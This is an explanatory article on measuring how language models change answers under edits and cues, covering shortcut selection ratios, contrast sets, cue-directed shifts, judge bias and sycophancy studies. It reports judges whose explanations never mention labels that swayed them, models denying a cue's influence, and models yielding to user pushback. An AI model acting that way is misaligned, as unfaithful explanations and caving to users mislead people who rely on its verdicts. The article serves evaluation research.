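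LLaMA2-13B showed such a preference on ARC-Challenge. It chose B or C in 85 per cent of its answers to the original version, although the right answer was B or C only 53 per cent of the time. Across 41 open models, Ok and colleagues measured the part of the letter preference that is equal for A and D, and equal for B and C. On average, its standard deviation was about half that of the whole preference.

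With five options, the reversal doesn't move the middle one. Option C keeps its letter, position and text in all three settings, so a model that always chose C would have a fluctuation rate of 0. LLaMA2-70B chose C on 74.5 per cent of the original MathQA questions, although C was right on only 22.6 per cent. Its fluctuation rate with the contents reversed was 37.8 per cent, by far its lowest of the three settings on MathQA, even though its accuracy was barely above the 20 per cent expected from guessing.

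LLaMA2-70B's other two rates on MathQA may partly reflect its response to an oddly lettered list, which it would not meet in an ordinary shuffled exam. With the letters reversed, it changed 73.7 per cent of its answers. Only about 25 per cent of its original answers were something other than C, so it must have moved away from C on nearly half the questions, although nothing about that option had changed. The letters, however, now ran from E to A. They also run backwards when the order is reversed with the letters attached, a setting in which the model changed 82.0 per cent of its answers. This affects the letter and order settings alike, so it doesn't obviously undermine the comparison between them, but it makes either one harder to compare with the contents-reversed setting.

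Ok and colleagues, like Hanna and Feng, instead ask each question once for every rotation of its options, so each text appears once in every position. For a question with four options, this takes four requests instead of two. Rotation moves every option and can detect a preference for the middle ones, but it covers only 4 of the 24 possible orders. The resulting rates are also not directly comparable with fluctuation rates, since four versions give an answer more chances to change than two. The letters stay in alphabetical order down the page, so each text's letter and position change together, and rotation alone can't show which of the two affects the model's answer.

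## What does the shortcut selection ratio count?

The shortcut selection ratio (SSR) counts unchanged answers as errors, whereas conflict rate and fluctuation rate count changed answers. SSR refers to two ratios, which Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues calculate from one part of their benchmark, MMLU-Pro+.

### How MMLU-Pro+ alters a question

MMLU-Pro has 12,032 questions with up to ten options each. The researchers added an option of the form "Both X and Y are correct" to 7,871 of them. The added option comes in three kinds.

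| Kind of pair | Questions | X | Y | Right answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 3,718 | The original right answer | A new right answer | The combined option |
| One correct | 2,124 | The original right answer | A wrong option from the list | The original right answer |
| Neither correct | 2,029 | A wrong option from the list | Another wrong option | The original right answer |

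OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the new correct answers. For mathematical questions, it rewrote a number or equation in another form. For other subjects, it looked for a second correct answer or reworded the original in more complex language.

One of the both-correct questions is "What number multiplied by 4 equals 36?" Its original options are the whole numbers from 6 to 15 in mixed order, with 9 at F. The edit adds option K, "36/4", and option L, "Both 9 and 36/4 are correct". Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-preview chose L. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2 72B chose F, which the benchmark marks as wrong.

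Without the other two kinds of pair, a model could get a perfect score by choosing "Both" whenever it appeared. That rule fails on all 4,153 questions with a false pair. Ignoring combined options would not lower a model's score on those questions, but the model would fail every both-correct question.

### The two ratios

For each both-correct question, the researchers compare the model's answer to the original version with its answer to the edited version. They then calculate:

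SSR-wrong = questions on which the model kept a wrong answer / all both-correct questions

SSR-partial = questions on which the model kept the original right answer / all both-correct questions

The second ratio is called "partial" because the original answer is still true but leaves out the new one. The table shows how some possible answers to the question about 36 count toward the ratios.

| Answer to the original | Answer to the edited version | Result |
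|---|---|---|
| 9 | Both 9 and 36/4 | Right |
| 9 | 9 | Counts towards SSR-partial |
| 9 | 36/4 | Wrong, but counts towards neither ratio |
| 12 | Both 9 and 36/4 | Right |
| 12 | 12 | Counts towards SSR-wrong |
| 12 | 9 | Wrong, but counts towards neither ratio |

The two ratios add up to the share of questions on which the model chose the same option twice. If SSR-wrong is 5 per cent and SSR-partial is 15 per cent, the model kept its answer on 20 per cent of the questions and changed it on 80 per cent. A judge with a conflict rate of 80 per cent would be nearly useless, but a good model could change its answer on 80 per cent of these questions.

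A low ratio could also belong to a poor model, because a changed answer is not necessarily right. Another question in the paper where both answers are correct asks about the disadvantage of grid search, a method that tries out many combinations of settings. The original right answer is that it "runs reasonably slow for multiple linear regression", and the new one is that it is computationally expensive for large datasets. Five of the six models chose only the new answer, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone chose the combined option. Neither ratio counts the five errors, because the new answer was not in the original list and choosing it can never count as keeping an earlier choice.

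Random guessing also produces a low SSR. Suppose a model guesses among ten options and then among the twelve in the edited version. It will pick its earlier option again about once in twelve questions, so the two ratios will add up to about 8 per cent. A model that knows the original answers but tends to overlook combined options could easily score worse.

### What the 2024 experiment found

Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues report that GPT-4o and Qwen2 72B kept their original choices most often, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B did so less often. O1-preview did better than GPT-4o but worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The paper shows the ratios only as bars in a chart, without printed values, so readers can learn little more than this ranking from it.

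All six models date from 2024, so the ranking provides little evidence about current models. There appear to be no published SSR values for models from 2025 or 2026. *None of the Others* (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2025) mentions the ratio in its review of earlier work but uses accuracy in its own experiments.

The accuracy figures mostly agree with the SSR ranking, once an apparent error is corrected. The paper reports that o1-preview had the smallest average loss of accuracy between MMLU-Pro and MMLU-Pro+, at 7.5 percentage points. Its average loss can't be that small, because its smallest loss in any single subject was 7.7 points. In computer science, the listed change is 67.9 points, exactly the same as its score on MMLU-Pro+. It looks as if the MMLU-Pro score was missing and counted as zero, which made the change a gain. Including that gain in the average produces exactly the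 published 7.5 points.

Across the other 13 subjects, o1-preview lost 13.3 points on average, GPT-4o lost 14.3 and Qwen2 72B lost 11.9. The other three models lost between 8.5 and 10.2. The three models with the highest SSR also lost the most accuracy. Some agreement between SSR and accuracy loss is expected, because SSR-partial counts only questions that the model answered correctly before the edit and incorrectly after it.

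Llama 3.1 405B shows why a low SSR needs a second measure beside it. The paper also reports a correct pair identification ratio, which uses all three kinds of altered question:

correct pair identification ratio = true pairs chosen / false pairs chosen

Here a true pair is a combined option in which both parts are correct, and a higher pair ratio is better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest ratio, 10.26, which means it chose about 10 false pairs for every 100 true ones. Llama 3.1 405B had the lowest, 2.80, or about 36 false pairs per 100 true ones. Llama's low SSR may therefore come partly from a readiness to choose combined options whether or not they are true. A model that always chose "Both" would have an SSR of zero but a pair ratio of only about 0.9 (3,718 divided by 4,153).

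The pair ratio is incomplete too, because it doesn't count the true pairs that a model misses. A model that chose 100 true pairs and 10 false ones would have a ratio of 10, the same as one that chose 3,000 and 300, although the first model missed nearly all of the 3,718 true pairs. The first model would probably have a high SSR. The ratio also depends on the mix of questions. With twice as many false-pair questions, the same model's ratio would be about half as large.

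### Why the denominator matters

The two SSR formulas divide by the number of all both-correct questions, including those where the model could not have made the error being counted. A model can keep a wrong answer only if its first answer was wrong, so SSR-wrong combines how often the model is wrong at first with how often it keeps those wrong answers.

Suppose two models answer 100 both-correct questions.

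| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers to the original version | 30 | 50 |
| Wrong answers kept after the edit | 15 | 20 |
| SSR-wrong | 15% | 20% |
| Share of initial errors kept | 50% | 40% |

Model B has the higher SSR-wrong, but it is less persistent, since it keeps only two in five of its errors and Model A keeps half. To compare persistence, one should divide by the initial errors:

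share of initial errors kept = wrong answers kept / wrong answers to the original version

SSR-wrong is this share multiplied by the initial error rate, so it can't exceed that rate. A model that starts with a 10 per cent error rate can't have an SSR-wrong above 10 per cent, even if it repeats every error.

SSR-partial has the opposite problem. It can't exceed the model's initial accuracy, so a stronger model can score higher because it has more right answers to keep. A model that is right on 90 of 100 questions and keeps a third of those answers has an SSR-partial of 30 per cent. One that is right on 40 and keeps half scores only 20 per cent, although it fails to switch to the combined option after a larger share of its right answers. Dividing by the number of initially right answers corrects this.

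The difference is large enough to matter for the models in the paper. Judging by the published scores and losses, o1-preview answered about 82 per cent of the original MMLU-Pro questions correctly, excluding computer science, and Gemini 1.5 Pro about 67 per cent. If each model had kept one in five of its right answers at those accuracies, SSR-partial would have been about 16 per cent for o1-preview and 13 per cent for Gemini. Some of o1-preview's apparent disadvantage may therefore come from its higher accuracy. Accuracy doesn't explain the gap between Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2 72B, because Qwen2 72B started from a similar accuracy of about 65 per cent.

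### Does a kept answer show anchoring?

Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues interpret a high SSR as a sign of anchoring bias, the tendency to stay too close to a first number or choice, and a low SSR as the ability to adapt to new information. Both interpretations assume that the model had access to its first answer when it gave the second.

The paper does not describe any step in which the model sees its earlier answer. If the researchers sent the two versions as separate requests, as is usual in such tests, the model had no record of its first answer and no indication of which options had been added. A "kept" answer would then mean only that two separate answers were the same.

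Ignorance alone can produce that result. A student who thinks that 12 times 4 is 36 will choose 12 from both the original list and the longer one, even if the two tests are a year apart. Likewise, a high SSR-wrong may show only that a model's mistaken beliefs are stable.

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) tested how seeing an earlier choice affects a model's next one. Models answered a question, received advice and then answered again. In one experiment they changed their answers in 17.2 per cent of cases when the first answer was visible and in 33.2 per cent when it was hidden. The gap of 16 percentage points is evidence that seeing the earlier choice made the models more likely to stick to it. But they also kept about two-thirds of their answers when they couldn't see them. An SSR experiment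 without this comparison can't separate the effect of seeing the earlier choice from other reasons for repeating it.

SSR-partial fits the idea of a shortcut better than the idea of anchoring. On an ordinary multiple-choice question, only one option is right, so a model can stop as soon as it finds it. On the question about 36, a model following that rule picks 9 and never considers whether 36/4 is also right. It can make this mistake without remembering an earlier answer.

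However, a model may also choose 9 after evaluating every option. Since 36/4 is another way of writing 9, a careful reader could reasonably take the simplest form as the intended answer. The benchmark treats the combined option as the only right one, but the question doesn't require every correct option. A model's choice may depend more on how it interprets exam conventions than on how well it handles division.

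Models also have trouble with other options that refer to the rest of the list. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways Questions Are Asked?* (2025) describes models that reasoned correctly but failed to choose "None of the above" or "Something else" when that was the correct answer. Instead, they kept recalculating to make their result match one of the numbers listed. This happened in about 29 per cent of the multiple-choice outputs from a Gemma model and 14 per cent of those from a Llama model.

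Sánchez Salido and colleagues found the same difficulty on a larger scale when they replaced the right option in 13,346 MMLU questions with "None of the other answers", which then became the right answer. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 84 to 58 per cent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 86 to 40 and GPT-3.5 Turbo's from 66 to 9, well below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The original right option was no longer in the list, so the models can't have erred by choosing it. The researchers suggest that models rely heavily on memory and may have learned that "none of the others" is rarely the right answer.

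A general reluctance to choose unusual options does not fully explain SSR. GPT-4o did better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet with "None of the other answers", but worse with the combined options of MMLU-Pro+. The two formats evidently cause different problems for different models.

### Contrast sets

Researchers were using answer-changing edits well before SSR. Gardner and colleagues introduced the term "contrast set" for a group of slightly edited versions of one test item, usually with a different right answer from the original, and built such sets for ten existing datasets. In one dataset, a model is given a pair of photographs and has to judge whether a sentence about them is true. The original sentence correctly describes two similarly coloured and similarly posed chow dogs face to face in one image. Replacing "chow dogs" with "cats", "two" with "three" or "similarly coloured" with "differently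 coloured" makes it false.

Models scored up to 25 per cent lower on the edited items than on the original test sets. The paper also proposes a stricter measure, contrast consistency, under which a model passes a set only if it gets every item right. A model that recognised and counted the animals correctly but ignored their colour would get two of the three edited sentences right and still fail the set.

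Contrast consistency checks each answer against the key, whereas SSR only counts certain answers that stayed the same. On the grid search question, five models switched to the new answer without choosing the combined one. They would fail a contrast set of the original and edited versions, but they don't add to either SSR ratio. A measure comparable to contrast consistency for MMLU-Pro+ would be the share of both-correct questions on which a model gets both versions right.

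The two papers also differ in who writes the edits. Gardner and colleagues recommend that a dataset's creators write them by hand, and estimate that for many datasets one person can produce roughly 1,000 edited items in about a week. They advise against using a model because the edits may then reflect its particular weaknesses. MMLU-Pro+ uses GPT-4o to produce all 3,718 new right answers and includes GPT-4o among the models it tests.

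Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues argue that writing the edits gave GPT-4o no unfair advantage, since it was not the best model and lost the most accuracy. But those results don't show how it would have scored on another model's edits. GPT-4o might have done even worse on those, or its own edits might have been unusually hard for it. A second set of edits, written by people or a different model, would help settle the question.

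A newer benchmark, *MATH-Perturb* (2025), applies a similar idea to mathematics. Many earlier benchmarks change a problem without changing the method that solves it. *MATH-Perturb* includes harder edits that make the original method fail. A model that still applies the original method may give a new answer that is also wrong, so counting unchanged answers would miss the error.

### Undersensitivity

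In *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020) study models that keep the same answer when a question's meaning changes. They call this undersensitivity and contrast it with oversensitivity, in which a model changes its answer although the meaning is the same. SSR tests for undersensitivity, while conflict rate and fluctuation rate test for oversensitivity.

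Their experiment used BERT Large, an early language model that they trained to answer questions about short passages. The training data, SQuAD2.0, included questions that the passage does not answer, so the model could reply that there was no answer. One passage says that the Spanish renamed Fort Caroline "San Mateo" after attacking it. When asked what Fort Caroline was renamed to, the model answered correctly with a probability of 98 per cent. When the researchers replaced "Fort Caroline" with "Robert Oppenheimer" in the question, the model still answered "San Mateo", with a probability of 99 per cent.

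The researchers searched automatically for such edits by replacing names with other names of the same type, or other words with words of the same grammatical class. An edit counted as a success only if the model gave the same answer with a higher probability than before, a condition that SSR does not have. They then calculated the share of questions with at least one successful edit, excluding those the model had called unanswerable.

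Even a small search that changed one word succeeded on more than 60 per cent of the questions, and a larger search reached 95 per cent. When the search replaced names instead, a small one succeeded on 34 per cent and larger ones on more than half. These figures are not comparable with SSR values, because Welbl and colleagues tried many edits per question and needed only one to succeed, whereas MMLU-Pro+ makes a single edit without searching for one that succeeds.

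Automatic edits don't always change the right answer, so Welbl and colleagues checked 100 successful edits of each type by hand. Of the edits that replaced names, 84 per cent produced a proper question that needed a different answer or had none in the passage. Only 51 per cent of the other word replacements did. The rest were ungrammatical, made no sense or still had the same right answer. A high rate of unchanged answers is much weaker evidence of undersensitivity when nearly half the edits are faulty.

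The same concern applies to MMLU-Pro+. The paper reports a manual check of 100 questions of each kind, but not how many errors it found. If one of GPT-4o's new answers is wrong, the combined option is wrong too, and a model should keep the original answer. SSR would still count this as a failure. If 10 per cent of the new answers were wrong, a model that knew every subject perfectly would have an SSR-partial of 10 per cent.

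## Do changed answers move toward the cue?

Conflict rate and fluctuation rate count every changed answer, whether or not it moves toward the cue. Suppose a tester adds the remark "I think it's C" to a multiple-choice question. A model may then switch from A to C, from A to B or from C to A. Only the switch from A to C is what one would expect from a model that relies on the remark. If a model switches to C much more often than away from it, the remark is probably influencing its answers. If it switches equally often in all directions, the cause may be chance or the longer prompt.

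The cue-directed shift measures this pull. For a cue that suggests answer X:

cue-directed shift = P(answer = X with cue) − P(answer = X without cue)

*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) applied the formula to 2,116 multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Each question came with the sentence "A domain expert reviewing this question concluded that the answer is (X)". X was always a wrong option, so a model couldn't move to it by working out the right answer. The shift was 68.3 percentage points for Qwen3-1.7B, 63.8 for Llama-3.2-3B and 65.0 for Qwen3-8B.

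The second term matters because the models chose X on about 22 per cent of the questions even without the cue. A model may pick X by mistake or, as Eftekharizadeh notes, because it tends to favour early options. With the cue, Qwen3-1.7B chose X about 90 per cent of the time, but it would have given nearly a quarter of those answers anyway. The starting rate also limits the shift to at most 78 points for a model that chooses X on 22 per cent of the questions without the cue.

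Eftekharizadeh calls this measure a "flip rate", a name that many papers use for the change rate. The two are related but different:

cue-directed shift = share of answers that moved to X − share that moved away from X

Suppose adding a cue to 100 questions moves 30 answers to X and 10 away from X, while another 15 switch between two other options. The change rate is 55 per cent, but the cue-directed shift is only 20 points. As with conflict rates and win rates, the change rate can't be smaller than the shift. Qwen3-1.7B's shift was 68.3 points, so it must have changed at least 68.3 per cent of its answers.

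### One name for two measures

Two papers on judge models use the term "verdict shift rate" for different quantities. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the experiment to six models and more kinds of cue. In both, a judge chose the better of two responses, either explanations from a Reddit forum (the ELI5 dataset) or short stories (LitBench), with 100 pairs from each dataset.

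The prompt listed the responses, followed by made-up information about them, for example that Response 1 was written in 2025 and Response 2 in 1950. The researchers then swapped this information between the responses without changing the order of the responses themselves.

Both papers define the verdict shift rate in words as the share of verdicts that change when the labels swap:

share of changed verdicts = (1/N) × Σ I(vᵢ ≠ wᵢ)

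This is the conflict rate formula, with the labels swapped instead of the replies. The tables and charts in both papers, however, report something else:

difference in selection rates = P(first response chosen, labels new–old) − P(first response chosen, labels old–new)

In *The Silent Judge*, GPT-4o chose the first ELI5 response 72 times out of 100 when it was labelled "new" and 42 times when it was labelled "old". The reported rate is the difference, 30 per cent. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Claude 3 Haiku has a rate of 71 per cent for the same labels on LitBench and −6 per cent for labels giving the writer's gender. Because the rate can be negative, it isn't a share.

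The difference and the share match only if all the changes are in the same direction. Three hypothetical judges, with 100 pairs each, illustrate how the two measures can differ when they are not.

| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First response wins only when labelled "new" | 30 | 45 | 20 |
| First response wins only when labelled "old" | 0 | 15 | 20 |
| Same response wins both times | 70 | 40 | 60 |
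| Difference in selection rates | 30 points | 30 points | 0 points |
| Share of changed verdicts | 30% | 60% | 40% |

Verdicts that change in opposite directions cancel out in the difference between two figures, but they all count toward the share of verdicts that changed. With GPT-4o's figures of 72 and 42, that share could be anywhere from 30 to 86 per cent.

This affects a conclusion in *The Judge Who Never Admits*. The differences for gender labels lie between about −6 and +4 points, and Marioriyad and colleagues conclude that the judges are effectively insensitive to these labels. No judge had a strong overall preference for male or female writers, but a judge that favoured women as writers of love stories and men as writers of war stories could have a difference of zero while relying on the label in many of its verdicts. The share of changed verdicts would reveal this, although it would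 also include chance changes.

### Cues in both directions

Swapping two labels moves both at once, so the difference in selection rates combines the attraction of "new" with any aversion to "old". Separating the two effects requires a third version without labels. Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) used such a design in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, posing each choice between two options without a cue, with a cue favouring option A and with a matching cue favouring option B.

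One of their three tasks was a moral dilemma about which of two groups to save from death, such as three men or five women. Another used questions about social stereotypes from the benchmark BBQ, with the answer "unknown" removed. The third used everyday dilemmas from DailyDilemmas, with cues that favoured a value instead of a group of people. The cues included a claimed survey result, the user's own preference, an emotional appeal and a statement that a helpful and thoughtful assistant would favour one group. A longer kind of cue gave three worked examples that all favoured the same group. The researchers tested models from five families, each with and without step-by-step reasoning.

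The average shift in the choice rate was 15.0 percentage points on the group dilemmas, 17.7 on BBQ and 12.3 on DailyDilemmas. These shifts are 5 to 14 times as large as the drift between two runs without a cue. In the most extreme case, DeepSeek V3.2 chose one option 47 per cent of the time on a set of BBQ questions about age when there was no cue. Adding a one-sentence cue changed this to 2 or 95 per cent, depending on which group the cue favoured.

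The two directions often had unequal effects. Blandfort and colleagues measure the inequality in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of an answer divided by the chance of the alternative, because a choice rate that is already near 100 per cent has little room to rise:

steerability toward A = log-odds of A with the cue for A − log-odds of A without a cue

asymmetry = steerability toward B − steerability toward A

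Suppose a model chooses A and B equally often without a cue. The cue for A raises A's share to 80 per cent, and the cue for B raises B's share to 60 per cent. Steerability is about 1.39 toward A and 0.41 toward B, so the asymmetry is −0.98 and the model is easier to steer toward A. A test without cues would miss this difference because it would show only the even split.

Such hidden asymmetries were common. Among the conditions (combinations of model, scenario and cue type) in which a model's choices did not differ detectably from an even split, 44.4 per cent on the group dilemmas and 39.3 per cent on BBQ had a statistically significant asymmetry. After correction for the large number of tests, the figures were 43.0 and 28.6 per cent. The rate on DailyDilemmas was only 8.8 per cent, but an even split means less there because the two options stand for different values.

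An asymmetry is not necessarily a fault. On BBQ questions that asked which person had some negative trait, models tended to pick the low-income person, but cues moved them away from this stereotype much more easily than toward it. The group dilemmas have no answer key, so a shift there shows that the model is sensitive to the cue, but not that its new choice is worse. In other settings, a user's stated preference can be a good reason to give a different answer.

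Some cues had the opposite of their intended effect, which Blandfort and colleagues call backfiring. Backfiring accounted for 17.7 per cent of the significant effects on the group dilemmas, 10.5 per cent on BBQ and 0.2 per cent on DailyDilemmas. Unusually, about three-quarters of the significant effects for GPT-5.2 without reasoning were backfires on the group dilemmas and BBQ. When models wrote out their reasoning, backfires often came with remarks about fairness or discrimination, as if the model were correcting for the cue.

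A cue that backfires still influences the model, but the shift is negative because the model moves away from the cue. Positive and negative shifts can cancel in an average over models or types of cue. The audit's main text does not state whether the three average shifts include backfires as negative numbers. If they do, the averages understate how far the cues moved the models.

On the group dilemmas, reasoning weakened the effect of user preferences, emotional appeals and role-play by about 65 per cent on average. But it more than tripled the effect of the worked examples, on both the group dilemmas and BBQ. The written reasoning suggests that this increase occurred because models treated the examples as evidence of a hidden rule they were supposed to follow. Averaging over all cues would hide these opposite effects.

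### Do explanations mention the cue?

A shift shows that a cue affected the answers, but the model's explanations may not mention the cue. *The Silent Judge* measured the cue acknowledgement rate, the share of explanations that mention the cue, and found that it was zero for both models and every kind of label. The judges explained their verdicts by qualities such as clarity and completeness.

The results were more varied across the six models in *The Judge Who Never Admits*. The table shows the results for three of these models with the labels "new" and "old".

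| Judge | Dataset | Difference in selection rates | Explanations that mention the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | ELI5 | 30 points | 0% |
| GPT-4o | LitBench | 16 points | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | ELI5 | 37 points | 46% |
| Gemma 3 27B | LitBench | 31 points | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | ELI5 | 32 points | 57% |
| Qwen3-235B | LitBench | 29 points | 5% |

Gemma and Qwen often mentioned the date when they judged explanations and almost never when they judged stories, although the date affected their verdicts on stories nearly as much. The reasons they gave therefore don't reliably show whether the date affected a verdict.

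Mentioning a cue is also weak evidence of relying on it. When the labels gave the writer's ethnicity, Qwen referred to them in 46 per cent of its ELI5 explanations, but the difference in selection rates was only −3 points. Eftekharizadeh found a related pattern after asking models why they had chosen the option that the supposed expert named. Qwen3-8B mentioned the expert in 3.1 per cent of its explanations when its own answer had followed the cue and in 16.7 per cent when it had not. Many of the mentions were evidently disagreements. (The explanations stopped after 48 tokens, which cut off a few mentions.)

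The ideal acknowledgement rate can be below 100 per cent. If the label decides the verdict on 30 of 100 pairs, a judge needs to mention it only on those 30. A rate of zero is still too low for GPT-4o on ELI5, because at least 30 of its verdicts depended on the label.

After some of the choices, Blandfort and colleagues asked the model directly whether anything in the prompt had tried to influence it and, if so, whether this had worked. When a cue had significantly backfired, 78 per cent of the time the model identified the cue but denied that it had any effect. DeepSeek was an exception on the group dilemmas, where it usually admitted that the cue had pushed it the other way.

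Many of these denials may be true. A backfire is a change in the choice rate over many trials, and on many of those trials the model would have made the same choice without the cue. If a cue lowers a choice rate from 50 to 30 per cent, it may have changed only a fifth of the choices. Some of the denials must be false, but the experiment doesn't show which.

### When a user pushes back

A user's disagreement is one of the most closely studied cues. Researchers call a model's tendency to give in to it sycophancy, and often report a single flip rate for each model. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) tested how much this rate depends on experimental design, using about 760,000 trials on eleven commercial models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

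Each trial replays a short conversation consisting of a question, the model's earlier answer, one line from the user and a request to answer again. The control is the same conversation without the user's line. Most of the results concern 240 short stories about a moral choice, which the model has to call "wrong" or "acceptable". The effect of a line is:

effect = share of verdicts that change with the line − share that change in the control

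Four of the nine lines are opinion lines, which state a verdict. Three of these assert the opposite of the model's answer with varying confidence, and one supports the answer. The other five are dispute lines, which challenge the answer without naming another, three politely and two with insults. Because only two verdicts are possible, any change after an opposing opinion is always to the user's verdict, so the effect is a cue-directed shift. A dispute line names no verdict, so its effect shows only that the model changed its answer.

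The models' rankings on the opposing opinions were almost unrelated to their rankings on the civil disputes. Huang and Zhang compared rankings of ten models using a correlation that is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. (GPT-6 Astra was added to the study too late for this analysis.) The average correlation was 0.82 among the three opinions and 0.88 among the three disputes, but −0.01 between opinions and disputes. For example, GPT-5 mini moved 38.1 points after a fairly confident opinion and 4.7 after a mildly worded dispute, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 moved 2.9 points after the opinion and 15.2 after the dispute. Which of these two models looks more sycophantic therefore depends on the line used. The separation between opinions and disputes also appeared in a second round with 80 new stories and reworded lines.

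#### Why undecided models move more

Before the pushback, Huang and Zhang had each model judge every story 21 times. If p is the share of one of the two verdicts, the model's indecision is:

u = 1 − |2p − 1|

This measure is 0 when all 21 verdicts agree and approaches 1 when they split evenly. Across the ten models, the effect of the fairly confident opinion was 39.7 points larger on stories with at least 4 dissenting verdicts than on stories with none. For the mild dispute, the difference was 36.5 points. Opus 5 was the exception and did not move at any level of indecision.

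The reason is probably the same as for judges comparing two similar replies, where a small preference for one position can outweigh a small difference in quality. Suppose a user's opinion multiplies the odds of the suggested verdict by four. A verdict the model would have given 50 per cent of the time then rises to 80 per cent, while one it would have given 1 per cent of the time rises only to about 4 per cent.

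A model's overall score therefore depends on how many undecided cases the test contains:

overall effect = Σ (share of stories at each level of indecision × average effect at that level)

Claude Sonnet 5 moved 25.5 points on average after the fairly confident opinion. On the ten stories where it was most undecided, it moved 91.7 points, which is a better guide to its behaviour in a hard case. But those ten stories are too few to contribute more than about 4 points to the overall figure. On the many stories where its 21 verdicts had agreed, it still moved 17.5 points. For the three models that opinions moved most, such stories contributed about half of the total effect. (Agreement in 21 trials doesn't prove certainty, since a model that dissents one time in ten would agree with itself 21 times in a row about 11 per cent of the time.)

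#### The earlier answer and the form of the reply

The effect also depends on which answer the user challenges. In most trials, the user challenged the verdict that the model usually gave. When Huang and Zhang replaced it with a verdict that the model had given in only a minority of its 21 attempts, the fairly confident opinion had an effect of 32.5 to 76.8 points in nine of the ten models. Because the user was now arguing for the model's usual verdict, a move toward the cue in such a case mostly shows the model returning to that verdict rather than deferring to the user.

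The correlation between the opinion and dispute rankings also depended on the form of the reply. It was near zero in the main experiment, where models replied freely and ended with a fixed line giving their verdict, but rose to 0.65 when they had to answer yes or no. Part of the reason is that pushback made many models more likely to say "no", whatever the question. If a model has called an action wrong, a later "no" counts as a change when the question is "Was the action wrong?" but as keeping the verdict when it is "Was the action acceptable?" Huang and Zhang therefore used both questions and averaged the results, although this removes the bias only when the rates of change on both can still rise or fall. On the question where a change requires a "yes", so that a drift toward "no" can't inflate the rate of change, the correlation was 0.34.

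A flip rate also counts cases where a user talks a model out of a right answer together with cases where a user corrects a wrong one. Separating them requires a test with an answer key.

### When only the probability moves

A model can be sensitive to a cue without changing any of its answers. Most language models calculate a probability for each possible answer, and at temperature 0 they give the most likely one. In a choice between two options, a cue that lowers the probability of that answer from 95 to 70 per cent leaves the output unchanged, while a cue that lowers it from 51 to 49 per cent changes the output. A count of changed answers therefore misses the 25-point drop and includes the 2-point drop.

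Borah, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *BeliefSim*, report both kinds of effect. They trained models to predict whether a person would believe a news claim, given the person's demographic group and some of their beliefs. To test for shortcuts, they removed or altered a suspected shortcut feature and measured how many predictions changed. They also calculated what they call the probability delta:

probability change = (1/N) × Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

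Here pᵢ is the probability of the model's original prediction on item i with the feature in place, and qᵢ is the probability of the same prediction after the edit.

Two of their results show how far the measures can diverge. A version of Qwen changed none of its predictions on one test set, but its probabilities moved by an average of 4.3 percentage points. A version of Mistral changed 3.2 per cent of its predictions on another set, but its probabilities moved by an average of only 0.24 points. Even if all of that movement came from the changed predictions, they could have moved by only about 7 points on average, so they must have been close to an even split from the start.

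The probability change ignores direction because its formula takes the absolute value of each movement. The signed change in the probability of the answer that the cue suggests would be a more sensitive form of the cue-directed shift. Calculating it requires access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide, but repeated sampling can be used instead. Blandfort and colleagues asked the model to make each choice eight times with the randomness switched on, so a rise in a choice's probability from 50 to 60 per cent could show up in the choice rate over many questions even if the most likely choice stayed the same.

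Borah and colleagues point out that a model with a low value on either measure may still pick up information about the person's demographic group from correlated features, such as the person's beliefs. A high value doesn't prove stereotyping, since age or education can be real evidence of what someone believes. For untrained, prompted models, Borah and colleagues therefore also used claims that the groups had judged alike, where the group label was no help. On those claims, swapping the education label changed a third of Llama-3-8B's predictions and none of Mistral-7B's.

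### Adding a cue and removing one

Eftekharizadeh added a cue to ordinary questions, while Borah and colleagues removed or altered a feature that was already there. Adding and removing a cue give the same change rate if both tests use the same items and the same pair of prompts, because each item yields the same two answers in either order. In practice, the rates often differ.

One reason is the choice of denominator. Suppose a model answers X on 22 of 100 questions without a cue and on 90 with it, and no answer moves away from X. The cue has changed 68 answers, but researchers may report that same change as different percentages. A researcher who adds the cue may divide by the 78 answers that were not already X and report that 87 per cent moved to X. A researcher who removes the cue may divide by the 90 X answers and report that 76 per cent disappeared.

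Removing one cue at a time can also miss an effect when cues overlap. Suppose the evidence favours B by 1 point and each of two cues adds 2 points to A. Either cue alone is enough to change the model's answer from B to A. With both present, A leads by 3 points, and removing one still leaves A ahead by 1, so the answer doesn't change. Naturally occurring cues often come in such groups, so a low rate of changed answers after removal is weaker evidence against shortcut reliance than it appears.

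Finally, removing a cue also shortens the prompt and may make it unusual. Borah and colleagues trained their models on prompts that described a person, so a prompt without that description would be unlike anything in the training data, and the prediction might change for that reason. Adding a sentence has a similar problem, since any extra sentence might change the answer. One solution is to replace the cue with neutral text of the same length, as Eftekharizadeh did in one experiment on the models' internal workings. Another is to compare two cues that differ only in the answer they suggest. This keeps the length and wording almost the same but doesn't show what the model would have answered without a cue.

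## How many answers would have changed without the cue?

When a tester adds a cue, the change rate includes some answers that would have changed anyway. A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, and it can also change its answer after an edit unrelated to the cue, such as an extra blank line.

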